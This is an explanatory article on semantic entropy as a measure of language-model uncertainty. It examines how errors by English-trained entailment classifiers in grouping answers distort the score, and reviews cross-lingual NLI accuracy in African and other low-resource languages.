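# Entailment models in semantic entropy for non-English languages

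## What is semantic entropy, and what does the entailment model do in it?

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a large language model is about its answer to a question. To compute it, one randomly samples several answers to the same question from the model, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy across the groups. The entropy is zero when every answer falls in one group and grows as the answers spread over more groups. A high value suggests that the answer depends on chance. The method needs no labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so it is easy to apply to new subjects and models.

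A second, much smaller model usually groups the answers by meaning. It is an entailment model, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The entailment models that researchers use most for this purpose learned the task from English sentences. The formula for semantic entropy is not specific to English, so one can compute a score for answers in Bengali or Yoruba just as easily, but the score doesn't show whether the model grouped those answers correctly. The worry is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little text and few labelled datasets available for training models.

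The entailment model is plausibly the least reliable part of the method in those languages, but this remains a hypothesis. Researchers have rarely measured grouping errors for each language. Most of the evidence comes from indirect measures, such as entailment models' accuracy on separate test sets, or from calculations, such as how a given error rate would affect the score.

### Why entropy over wordings misleads

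Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a set of outcomes with probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, a certain outcome has an entropy of 0, two equally likely outcomes have 0.69, and ten equally likely outcomes have 2.30.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. An obvious way to measure the model's uncertainty is therefore to calculate the entropy over possible answers, treating each distinct string of words as a separate outcome.

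For free text this goes wrong, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, pointed out when they introduced semantic entropy. The classes of an image classifier exclude one another, so probability on one class is probability taken away from the rest. Sentences do not work like that. A model that gives similar probabilities to "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" has a high entropy over strings and no uncertainty that anyone cares about. The same goes for "10 cents" and "$0.10", an example from Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*

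Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these strings is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model now gives 0.9 of its probability to one answer.

### The method step by step

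Semantic entropy takes the entropy over meanings instead. The first step is to sample N answers to the question. N is typically ten, since Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty and saw no significant gain beyond ten. There is less agreement on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less frequent. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, because higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled at temperature 1 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the *Nature* paper that made the method widely known, and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details.

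The next step is grouping, which needs a test for whether two texts mean the same thing. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. A contradicts B if B must be false whenever A is true. If neither holds, the pair is neutral. Entailment has a direction. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" entails "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize", but the reverse pair is neutral because the shorter sentence leaves out the year and the field. Two texts therefore count as equivalent only if each entails the other. This test is called two-way entailment, or "bidirectional entailment" in most papers.

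The procedure runs as follows.

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own and let it represent that group.
2. Take the next answer and pair it with the representative of each existing group. Run the entailment model twice on every pair, once in each direction.
3. If both runs return "entailment", add the answer to that group.
4. If the answer matches no representative, open a new group with this answer as its representative.
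5. Continue until every answer has a group.

Papers usually call these answer groups "semantic clusters". Comparing a new answer with only one member of each group is a shortcut that relies on sameness of meaning being transitive, so that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. The outputs of an imperfect classifier need not be transitive, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the groups can depend on the order in which the answers are compared, though they noticed no real problems from this in practice. The shortcut reduces the number of comparisons. If no two answers match, ten answers still require 45 comparisons, and so 90 runs of the classifier, but ordinary questions need far fewer because the answers in Kuhn and colleagues' experiments fell into one to four groups on average.

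Implementations differ in what they count as entailment. Kuhn and colleagues use the most probable of the classifier's three labels. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a paper on deciding when to pass a question to a stronger model, requires the probability of entailment to exceed 0.5 in both directions. This is a little stricter, since entailment can be the most probable of three labels with a probability of only 0.4.

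With the groups in hand, one computes

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and p(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer with the meaning of group c. There are two ways to obtain p(c).

If the language model exposes its token probabilities, one can add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a long answer has a lower probability than a short one even when the model is equally confident in both. Farquhar and colleagues correct for length by averaging the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of summing them. The group totals can then exceed one, so they divide each total by the sum over all groups. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) also weights the groups by normalised sequence probabilities.

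When only the text of the answers is available, as with many commercial models, p(c) is the number of answers in the group divided by N. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performs about as well. The entailment model matters most in this version because, once the answers exist, the formula depends only on the group sizes, which the entailment model alone determines.

### A small example

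Ten samples for the question about the capital of France might contain "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once.

The first answer, "Paris", opens group 1. When "It's Paris" comes up, the classifier compares it with "Paris" in both directions, returns "entailment" twice, and the answer joins group 1. "London" fails against "Paris" and opens group 2. At the end group 1 has nine answers and group 2 has one, so the discrete version gives p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, and

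H = −(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.33

If the classifier had missed the link between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the answers would have formed three groups and the score would have been 0.94, the same as the entropy over strings. Some papers rescale the score. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that scores lie between 0 and 1 whatever the sample size. Here that gives 0.33 / 2.30, or about 0.14.

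The 2023 paper defines semantic entropy by the formula above but estimates it as the plain average of −log p(c) over the groups, which gives an improbable group as much weight as a probable one. Read literally, this estimator gives 1.20 for the example's groups of 0.9 and 0.1 (again by arithmetic). Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, which gives 0.33 again. Anyone comparing scores across papers should check which estimator produced them.

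### Why the question goes in with the answers

"Paris" is not a statement on its own, so strictly speaking it cannot entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does when read as an answer to a question about France's capital. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer before comparing them. The classifier receives the question with answer A, a separator, and the question with answer B, then runs again with the two halves swapped. Farquhar and colleagues do the same with their entailment classifier, and they also include the question in the prompt when they use a general-purpose language model instead.

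Including the question is almost essential for one-word answers. "Paris" and "London" are just names and cannot contradict each other on their own, but a classifier can recognise a contradiction when they are given as answers to the same question. Including the question matters less for full-sentence answers, because they usually restate what it asked.

Outside English, the question is also in the other language, so an English-trained classifier has to process unfamiliar text in every part of its input, even when the answers are names or numbers that look much the same in any language.

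### What the usual classifiers learned from

The entailment model in the 2023 paper was DeBERTa-large, a text-encoding model from Microsoft, fine-tuned on MultiNLI (often called MNLI). MultiNLI holds about 433,000 pairs of English sentences from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. For each starting sentence, crowd workers wrote one sentence that had to be true given the starting sentence, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Other DeBERTa classifiers were trained on both MultiNLI and SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has about 570,000 English pairs and takes its starting sentences from photo captions.

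The classifiers' training data contain labelled pairs only in English. The pairs are also not questions with short answers, so semantic entropy uses the classifiers on a slightly unfamiliar task even in English. Kuhn and colleagues knew this and checked the classifier by hand on 300 samples from each of their two datasets. It agreed with their labels over 90% of the time.

### What the method achieved in English

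The usual measure of how well an uncertainty score works is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and chance is 0.5. The 2023 paper reverses this definition in one sentence, but its results follow the usual convention. Because the AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, a fault that raised every score by the same amount would not change it, but a fault that raised only some scores could lower it substantially.

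Kuhn and colleagues tested the method with OPT, a family of openly available language models, on about 8,000 questions from each of two English datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions without supporting text, and CoQA contains questions about a paragraph that the model can consult. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest they had the computing power to run, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-corrected entropy over strings reached 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping helped, but not by much. Counting the groups alone worked fairly well on TriviaQA (0.79) and less well on CoQA (0.66). On TriviaQA, the answers fell into 3.9 groups on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got the question right.

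In the *Nature* paper, semantic entropy beat entropy over strings by a wider margin, with an AUROC of 0.790 against 0.691, averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset. Farquhar and colleagues ran six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five English datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. They asked for full sentences and had GPT-4 mark each answer against a reference. Two methods that learn from examples of right and wrong answers did no better than 0.698. Full sentences leave more room for rewording than trivia answers do, which may be why grouping helped more here, though the models and the marking also differed.

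Farquhar and colleagues got the 0.790 in *Nature* using GPT-3.5 as the entailment model, which people who cite the result in support of a DeBERTa classifier tend to miss. They chose GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. They used DeBERTa only in a separate experiment on short biographies. Because DeBERTa had slightly lower recall, meaning it missed more of the true entailments, they loosened the test there and counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. The evidence for DeBERTa under the strict two-way test therefore comes mainly from the 2023 paper, which used older models and mostly short answers.

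Both papers also describe a limit unrelated to entailment. Semantic entropy detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the drug sotorasib names the correct protein target on one run and a slightly different, incorrect one on the next. If a model has learned a mistake from its training data and repeats it every time, all the answers fall into one group and the score is zero. No entailment model can fix that in any language, and these errors will account for part of any poor AUROC.

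### The default classifier in 2026

A few recent papers suggest that English-trained classifiers are still a common choice, though they are not a systematic sample. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* groups answers with deberta-large-mnli, the DeBERTa classifier described above. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) offers a choice between that classifier and GPT-3.5.

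Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, also uses deberta-large-mnli off the shelf and calls the result the original semantic-entropy detector, but he changes how responses are grouped. Because he scores single claims inside longer responses, he has the classifier compare each of 25 resampled responses with the claim and uses its three labels as the groups. This allows at most three groups, and each comparison runs in only one direction. Papers that use the same classifier and the name "semantic entropy" can therefore compute rather different quantities.

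All this is reasonable for English data. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 methods for detecting false answers on 17 datasets, is relevant to other languages. It computes semantic entropy with roberta-large-mnli, another classifier trained on MultiNLI. Li and colleagues say they used it because deberta-large-mnli would not run in their software environment. One of the 17 datasets is Belebele, a reading test that exists in many languages, so the benchmark uses an English-trained classifier by default in a multilingual evaluation. However, Belebele is multiple-choice and the prompt asks only for the letter of the correct option, so AUROC on it would reveal little about how the classifier groups freely worded answers in those languages.

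Besides two-way entailment, Liang and colleagues list language models acting as judges and sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) as ways to decide whether two answers are the same.

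## How do grouping errors change the uncertainty score?

An entailment model can make two kinds of grouping error. Over-splitting puts answers with the same meaning in different groups, and over-merging puts answers with different meanings in the same group. Because the discrete score depends only on the group sizes, one can calculate how either error changes it without running an experiment. The error rate of a real classifier in, say, Yoruba still has to be measured.

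### Splitting raises the score and merging lowers it

Entropy obeys a chain rule. Start with some grouping of the answers and divide one or more of its groups further to get a finer grouping. Then

H(finer) = H(coarser) + Σ P(c) · H(split within c)

The sum runs over the coarser groups c, and P(c) is each group's share of the answers. H(split within c) is the entropy of the pieces that c breaks into, calculated as though c were the whole sample. A group that stays whole adds zero and no term can be negative, so splitting never lowers the score. Merging reverses a split, so it never raises the score.

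In the example about the capital of France, a missed link raised the score from 0.325 to 0.943 by breaking the group of nine into groups of five and four. By the chain rule, the split adds its entropy (0.687) times the group's weight (0.9), which is 0.618.

Because of the weight P(c), an error changes the score more in a large group. If the classifier wrongly separates one of ten answers that all mean the same, the score rises from 0 to 0.33. If it wrongly joins two of ten answers that all differ, the score falls from 2.30 to 2.16, a small change.

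The chain rule holds whether the group probabilities come from counts or from token probabilities. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on five language models and four English datasets and found nearly identical distributions over the groups. Calculations with counts are therefore a fair guide to both.

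Splitting a group can lower the 2023 paper's score, which is a plain average of −log p(c) over the groups. Groups with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 score 3.08, but if the large group breaks into two halves, the score drops to 2.66 because the average now includes two fairly probable groups instead of one. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which also groups answers with deberta-large-mnli, averages over the sampled answers instead of the groups. Splitting then raises the score, as it usually does, because it can only shrink the probability of the group that an answer belongs to.

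### The two extremes

A classifier that never returns "entailment" puts each of the N answers in its own group, so the discrete score is log N for every question, or 2.30 with ten samples. A classifier that always returns "entailment" gives every question a score of 0. In both cases all questions tie, and the AUROC is 0.5 because it counts a tie as half a success. One has to look at the raw scores to tell which failure occurred.

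Few classifiers are likely to reach the upper extreme, because even a poor one should recognise two identical strings as equivalent. With a classifier that matches only identical strings, semantic entropy becomes entropy over wordings. In English, that is a weaker signal than semantic entropy but much better than chance. A classifier that missed every paraphrase would therefore remove the method's advantage, but probably not its whole signal. The damage from over-merging has no similar limit, since it can reduce the score to zero.

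### How a consistent model can look the less certain

Suppose a language model answers one question ten times with the same meaning, using three wordings that occur five, three and two times. The correct score is 0. If the classifier treats the three wordings as different meanings, the score is 1.03.

A model gives ten answers to a question, and they have three different meanings that appear four, three and three times. The correct score is 1.09. If the classifier wrongly treats the first two meanings as equivalent, it puts those seven answers in one group and the score falls to 0.61. The difference of 0.48 is the merged group's share of the answers (0.7) times the entropy of the four-to-three split within it (0.68).

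The model answers the first question consistently and guesses on the second, yet the first gets the higher score. Over-splitting alone can cause such a reversal. The over-split question scores 1.03, while a question with a real seven-to-three disagreement scores 0.61 when the classifier groups its answers correctly.

### How quickly missed links add up

Requiring entailment in both directions makes the method miss more pairs of answers that mean the same thing. If the classifier recognises a true entailment with probability r in each direction, and the two runs are independent, the link rate (the share of same-meaning pairs that the method recognises as equivalent) is r². A classifier that recognises 90% of true entailments in each direction therefore links only 81% of same-meaning pairs.

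The misses compound over the sample. Ten equivalent answers stay in one group only if all nine later answers match the first, which has probability (r²)^9. The table shows the results for ten answers with the same meaning but all different wordings, so the correct score is 0 in every row.

| Success rate per direction (r) | Link rate (r²) | All ten stay in one group | Average score | Share of such questions scoring above 0.6 |
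|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 70% | 0.11 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 15% | 0.43 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.6% | 0.86 | 89% |

These figures are calculated on the assumption that errors are independent and that each answer joins the first group whose representative it matches. The averages come from applying the chain rule for entropy repeatedly, each time separating the first group from the rest and treating the rest as a smaller sample. The cut-off of 0.6 in the last column is arbitrary. An eight-to-two split (0.50) falls below it and a seven-to-three split (0.61) falls above it.

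A three-way classifier would get an r of 0.33 by guessing. Even at r = 0.75, the average uncertainty score for ten equivalent answers is higher than the score for a real seven-to-three disagreement.

Accuracy figures partly hide how often a classifier misses links, because they combine missed links with false ones. In the hand check by Kuhn and colleagues, accuracy on TriviaQA was 92.7%. If half the pairs in such a test had the same meaning, and every error were a missed link, 93% accuracy would mean a link rate (the share of same-meaning pairs that are linked) of 0.86. Ten equivalent but differently worded answers would then stay together only 26% of the time. The real errors may well have included fewer missed links. McCabe and colleagues measured a link rate directly, though after grouping, on English questions for which a human annotator found a single meaning in all of a model's answers.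 A newer DeBERTa classifier kept 89% of those answer pairs together.

Ten samples usually miss some of the meanings a model might produce, so the score tends to be too low even when the grouping is perfect. McCabe and colleagues measured this bias against scores from 100 samples and noted that missed equivalences may instead bias the final estimate upwards. In a language where the classifier often separates answers that mean the same thing, the two biases partly cancel, so a plausible average score would not be evidence that the grouping worked.

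Correcting for unseen meanings could make over-splitting worse. One standard correction, which McCabe and colleagues build on, estimates the total number of meanings as kn/(n − f), where k is the number of groups, n the number of answers and f the number of groups with a single member. If a classifier puts seven of ten equivalent answers in one group and each of the other three in its own group, the formula gives 4 × 10/7, or about 5.7 meanings, when there is only one. A classifier with a low link rate produces these single-member groups.

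### False links

Requiring entailment in both directions reduces false links but increases missed ones. If the classifier wrongly returns "entailment" 14% of the time in each direction, and the two runs are independent, the false-link rate f is only about 2%.

A sample full of different answers, however, offers more chances for a false link. Ten distinct answers need 45 comparisons, and at a false-link rate of f, all of them stay apart with probability (1 − f)^45. That is 64% at f = 0.01, 40% at 0.02 and 10% at 0.05. A single false link between two answers that each occur once lowers the score by only 0.14, as above. The drop is much larger when the link joins two wordings that each occur many times. If a classifier can't tell two place names apart in an unfamiliar script, and a model gives each name five times, every copy of the second name joins the group of the first. The score then falls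 from 0.69 to 0, which indicates complete certainty even though the model is evenly split between two answers.

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, treated the judge of equivalence the same way, as linking pairs at random with one probability if their meanings match and another if they differ. Liu estimated both probabilities for six general-purpose language models acting as judges. The test texts were English sentences listing a fictional person's hobbies in shuffled order. The right answer was known because two such sentences mean the same if they list the same hobbies. The last two columns below are calculated from Liu's rates, on the same assumptions as before.

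| Judge | Link rate (measured) | False-link rate (measured) | Ten equivalent answers stay together | Ten different answers stay apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.17 | 0.00 | almost never | 80% or more |
| Cohere Command R | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1% | 10% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 3% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.07 | 29% | 4% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 0.96 | 0.15 | 69% | under 0.1% |
| Ministral 3B | 0.99 | 0.77 | 91% | almost never |

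Llama over-splits heavily, Ministral over-merges, and none of the six models does well in both derived columns. These are language models on an artificial task, so the rates don't transfer to a DeBERTa classifier or to real answers, but they show that judges differ in the direction of their errors as well as the number.

Liu's own entropy scores were much more accurate than the derived columns would suggest. The average error was at most 0.08 with the four middle judges in the table, compared with 0.13 to 0.27 for Ministral and 0.26 to 0.49 for Llama. The error was generally large when the link rate exceeded the false-link rate by less than 0.4, and small above that. But Liu's method compares every pair of texts, rather than using one representative per group, and looks for clusters in the whole pattern of links, so the other links outweigh a single wrong one. It also had 30 to 70 texts,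 whereas semantic entropy usually has ten. Much of the fragility in the arithmetic above comes from the grouping rule and only indirectly from the classifier.

### Why real errors are not independent

The formulas with powers of nine and 45 assume that comparisons are independent, but real ones are not, partly because answers repeat. A classifier returns the same label each time it sees the same pair of texts, so ten answers in three wordings give it two chances to miss a link instead of nine. At r = 0.75, those ten answers stay together 32% of the time, compared with 0.6% for ten different wordings. Short factual answers repeat a lot, so for them the table of missed links overstates how often errors occur. But it understates how much each error can change the score. If the classifier misses the link between two wordings that each occur five times, all five copies of one wording move to a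 separate group, and the score jumps from 0 to 0.69.

Errors also depend on the form of the answers. In English, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* found that entailment models gave low similarity to pairs of correct answers that differed mostly in length. Such errors are concentrated in questions where the language model alternates between a bare name and a full sentence. Implementation details can have a similar effect. In some runs, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* limited each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total, which would truncate long answers. An English tokenizer usually breaks words from other languages into more pieces, so the same limit would cut off answers in those languages after fewer words.

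Even an accurate link rate for a language does not determine the scores of individual questions, which also depend on how the errors are spread. Suppose two classifiers both have a link rate of 0.81 on questions where all ten answers mean the same thing in different words. One makes independent errors, and its average score is 0.43. The other finds every link on 81% of the questions and none on the rest, and its average score is 0.44. The first gives most questions a moderate score that is somewhat too high, while the second gives about four questions in five the correct score of 0 and the others the maximum of 2.30.

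### The order of the answers

Comparing each new answer with one representative per group makes the score depend on which answer comes first. Suppose a model gives a short answer four times, a medium-length one twice and a long one four times, all with the same meaning. The classifier matches the short answer with the medium one and the medium one with the long one, but not the short one with the long one. If a medium answer comes first, all the others match it and the score is 0. If a short answer comes first, the medium answers join its group, the long ones form a second group, and the score is 0.67. If the order is random, a medium answer comes first one time in five.

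*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) gives an example with dates. If a comparison rule treats a missing month and day as a wildcard, "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. Chejarla's implementation of semantic entropy also uses one representative per group, and he warns that with such rules the groups, and so the entropy, can depend on the order of the samples. He kept the order in which the model produced them. A less consistent classifier leaves more room for order effects.

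Some methods group outputs without choosing a representative for each group. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) links every pair of outputs that a language model judges similar and treats each connected set as a group, because the judgements may not be transitive. *HEDGE* (2025), which detects false answers about images, links outputs in much the same way, using two-way entailment and a filter for contradictions. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a claim joins a group if it matches any one member, and a later step splits the larger groups.

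Connected sets remove the dependence on order and make missed links almost harmless. At a link rate of 0.56, ten equivalent answers stay connected over 99% of the time if errors are independent, compared with 0.6% under the representative rule. However, one false link can merge two large groups. Suppose there are two real meanings, with five differently worded answers each, and a false-link rate of 2%. Across the 25 pairs of answers with different meanings, the chance of at least one false link is 40%, and a single false link lowers the score from 0.69 to 0. With one representative and no missed links, the chance that at least one answer is put in the wrong group is about 10%, and one misplaced answer only lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.67. The grouping rule therefore partly determines whether a weak classifier over-splits or over-merges, so comparing results from different implementations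 requires care.

### Shared thresholds and ranking quality

People use an uncertainty score to rank questions, for instance to send the most doubtful answers to a human reviewer, or to make the system abstain when the score is above a threshold. Grouping errors can make the score unreliable for either use without affecting the other.

If over-splitting added the same amount to every score in a language, the AUROC within that language would not change, but a threshold carried over from English would be too low. With a cut-off of 0.6 and an addition of 0.86, the system would abstain on every question in the language, including those where the model gave the same answer ten times. If over-merging lowered every score by the same amount, the threshold would be too high, which is more dangerous because the system would give users answers that the model was guessing at.

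A separate threshold for each language corrects a uniform shift. Pooling the languages in one evaluation also hides the problem. Suppose right answers score 0 and wrong answers 0.61 in English, and both score 0.86 higher in a second language. The AUROC is 1 within each language, but it falls to 0.75 when the languages are pooled with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in both, because right answers in the second language score higher than wrong answers in English.

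Over-splitting raises some scores more than others, because by the chain rule the increase depends on the groups. The score also can't exceed log N, so a question with ten different answers out of ten is already at the maximum. Low scores tend to rise more than high ones, which narrows the range. With r = 0.90 and independent errors, ten equivalent answers average 0.43 and a five-to-five disagreement averages 1.02. The gap between them is 0.59, down from 0.69 without errors, and it falls to 0.50 at r = 0.75. The disagreement still scores higher on average, but individual scores vary, so some pairs of questions swap order.

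Grouping errors damage the ranking far more when they affect only some questions than when they shift every score equally. Suppose that every right answer comes from a unanimous sample and every wrong one from a seven-to-three split, so the AUROC is 1. If the classifier then wrongly splits a fifth of the unanimous samples into groups of five, three and two, those questions score 1.03, above the 0.61 of the wrong answers, and the AUROC drops to 0.8. If the errors had instead added 1.03 to every score, the AUROC would still be 1. No choice of threshold can repair uneven errors, because the scores no longer fully separate right answers from wrong ones.

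Some direct evidence from English links bad grouping to bad ranking. Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, checked 100 of the entailment classifier's judgements by hand and found that only 61% were correct, against over 92% at lower temperatures. On CoQA, semantic entropy ranked answers better than length-corrected entropy over strings at ordinary settings, but worse at high temperatures. But many of the answers at temperature 1.5 were nonsensical strings of words from the source paragraph, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the classifier's errors from that of the language model's.

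Grouping errors can also make the method look better than it is. If wrong answers in some language tend to be longer and more garbled than right ones, a classifier that puts long, garbled answers in separate groups will give wrong answers higher uncertainty scores. This raises the AUROC for reasons unrelated to meaning, so the method can have a reasonably good AUROC in a low-resource language even when the grouping is poor.

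## How accurate are entailment models in languages they were not trained on?

The classifiers that recent semantic entropy papers use by default, such as deberta-large-mnli, were pretrained and fine-tuned on English text. The accuracy figures for other languages mostly come from multilingual entailment models, which were trained on text in many languages. An English-only classifier is unlikely to do better, so these figures probably overstate the accuracy of the default classifiers. They are also indirect evidence about semantic entropy, because they measure how often a classifier labels translated sentence pairs correctly, not how well it groups sampled answers.

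### How developers build a multilingual classifier

Developers start with a multilingual encoder, a network that turns text in any of its languages into vectors. The most common is XLM-R, which was trained to predict hidden words in unlabelled text from 100 languages. Another is mDeBERTa, the multilingual version of DeBERTa. Developers then fine-tune the encoder on labelled entailment pairs, usually the 393,000 English pairs in MultiNLI's training set, and run the resulting classifier on other languages. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer because the classifier was trained on no labelled examples in those languages.

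Developers can also add labelled pairs in other languages to the training data, usually by translating English pairs and keeping their labels. For example, Kowsher, Sobuj and colleagues (2023) trained XLM-R-large and mDeBERTa on entailment pairs in 15 languages, with an added objective that gives translations of the same sentence similar embeddings (*Contrastive Learning for Universal Zero-Shot NLI with Cross-Lingual Sentence Embeddings*). They tested the models on tasks such as detecting hate speech and clickbait, so their scores don't show how accurate the models are at entailment.

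Transfer works because the encoder gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. If "the shop is closed" has nearly the same vector in English and Swahili, a classifier that learned from the English vectors can also use the Swahili ones. In 2018 researchers had to create this similarity by holding an English encoder fixed and training a second encoder to match its output on translated sentences. XLM-R learns much of it from ordinary text, without labels marking which sentences are translations.

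The similarity could be weaker for a language that is rare or absent in the pretraining text, because the encoder has had little or no chance to learn what its words mean. The encoder's vocabulary also comes from that text, so it splits unfamiliar words into short fragments that carry little meaning. An unfamiliar script or grammar could weaken the similarity further.

### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from XNLI and datasets based on it. For *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) collected 7,500 new English sentence pairs using MultiNLI's procedure and hired translators to translate them into 14 other languages, including French, German, Hindi, Urdu and Swahili. The translators worked on the two sentences of each pair separately, and the researchers copied the labels from the English pairs.

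Later test sets reuse XNLI's pairs for languages further from English. IndicXNLI machine-translates them into 11 Indian languages, and AmericasNLI covers ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, including Quechua and Guaraní. Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) built AfriXNLI as part of *IrokoBench*, a larger benchmark for African languages. They hired professional translators for 15 languages and took Swahili from XNLI. Each language has 450 development pairs and 600 test pairs, split equally among the three labels, so a classifier that guesses at random or always returns the same label scores about 33%.

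A score of 40% on 600 pairs has a margin of error of about four points either way. Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, drew random subsets of AfriXNLI and found that scores varied a lot between draws until the subsets reached about 300 pairs, which they recommend as a minimum. This is consistent with the margin of error at 40% accuracy, which is about 14 points with 50 pairs and 6 points with 300. Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues also conclude that small subsets overstate accuracy. That is harder to accept, because a random subset has the same expected accuracy whatever its size.

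### What decides accuracy in a new language

Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders on the English pairs and tested them in every language. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three of these encoders and of GPT-4o with the best of five prompts. An asterisk marks a language missing from the encoder's pretraining text. AfroXLMR-large is XLM-R-large further pretrained on 17 African languages, and AfroXLMR-76L was further pretrained on 76 languages, including all those in the table.

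| Language | XLM-R-large | AfroXLMR-large | AfroXLMR-76L | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.5 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| French | 84.3 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Amharic | 75.8 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 71.8 |
| Swahili | 74.2 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| Hausa | 68.2 | 75.2 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| Xhosa | 63.5 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Zulu | 62.2* | 72.2 | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| Oromo | 59.2 | 69.7 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
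| Wolof | 43.8* | 39.8* | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| Shona | 41.2* | 68.0 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 40.5* | 64.5 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Sesotho | 39.7* | 69.2 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Igbo | 39.3* | 69.8 | 70.0 | 68.2 |
| Twi | 39.0* | 39.5* | 59.5 | 55.8 |
| Yoruba | 38.5* | 61.0 | 63.2 | 64.5 |
| Luganda | 37.7* | 57.8* | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| Ewe | 37.2* | 39.7* | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Lingala | 32.8* | 35.3* | 33.3 | 32.7 |

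XLM-R-large averages 68% accuracy on the five African languages in its pretraining text and 41% on the other eleven, which is only eight points above chance.

Whether a language was in the pretraining text matters more for accuracy than how much web text exists in that language. Adelani and colleagues list 749 MB of web text for Kinyarwanda and 630 MB for Hausa, but of the two, only Hausa was in XLM-R's pretraining text, and XLM-R scores 68% in Hausa and 41% in Kinyarwanda. Oromo has about a third as much web text as Yoruba, but XLM-R was pretrained on Oromo and not on Yoruba, and it scores 21 points higher in Oromo.

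The AfroXLMR columns come close to isolating the effect of pretraining text, since the labelled English pairs and the basic architecture stay the same. Accuracy in Sesotho, Igbo and Shona rises by 27 to 31 points when the further pretraining includes them. Accuracy in Ewe and Twi hardly changes with AfroXLMR-large, which was not pretrained on them, and then rises by about 20 points with AfroXLMR-76L, which was. These gains required no labelled examples in those languages.

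Pretraining on a closely related language can substitute for pretraining on the language itself. XLM-R's pretraining text included Xhosa but not the closely related Zulu, and the model scores almost the same in both. The languages must be closely related, since XLM-R scores only about 40% in each of Shona and Sesotho, which belong to the same Bantu family as Swahili and Xhosa.

An unfamiliar script seems to matter less than one might expect. XLM-R-large does better in Amharic, which has its own script, than in any other African language tested. Poor tokenisation probably does some harm, but these results can't separate its effect from that of missing training text, since both affect the same languages.

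If the pattern in African languages holds elsewhere, accuracy should be much higher in the Indian languages than in the Indigenous languages of the Americas, because XLM-R's pretraining text includes all 11 languages in IndicXNLI and none of the ten in AmericasNLI.

The language models tested in *IrokoBench* date from 2024 and are several generations old, so their scores are not a guide to current systems. GPT-4o did about as well as the best encoder, averaging 64% across the African languages against 66% for AfroXLMR-76L. Others did far worse. GPT-3.5, which Farquhar and colleagues used as the entailment model for their main result, scored 70% in English but averaged 42% in the African languages, so its good agreement with human raters in English would not have carried over. Prompt wording also made a large difference for some models. The multilingual model mT0-XXL averaged 51% with one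 prompt and 33% with another.

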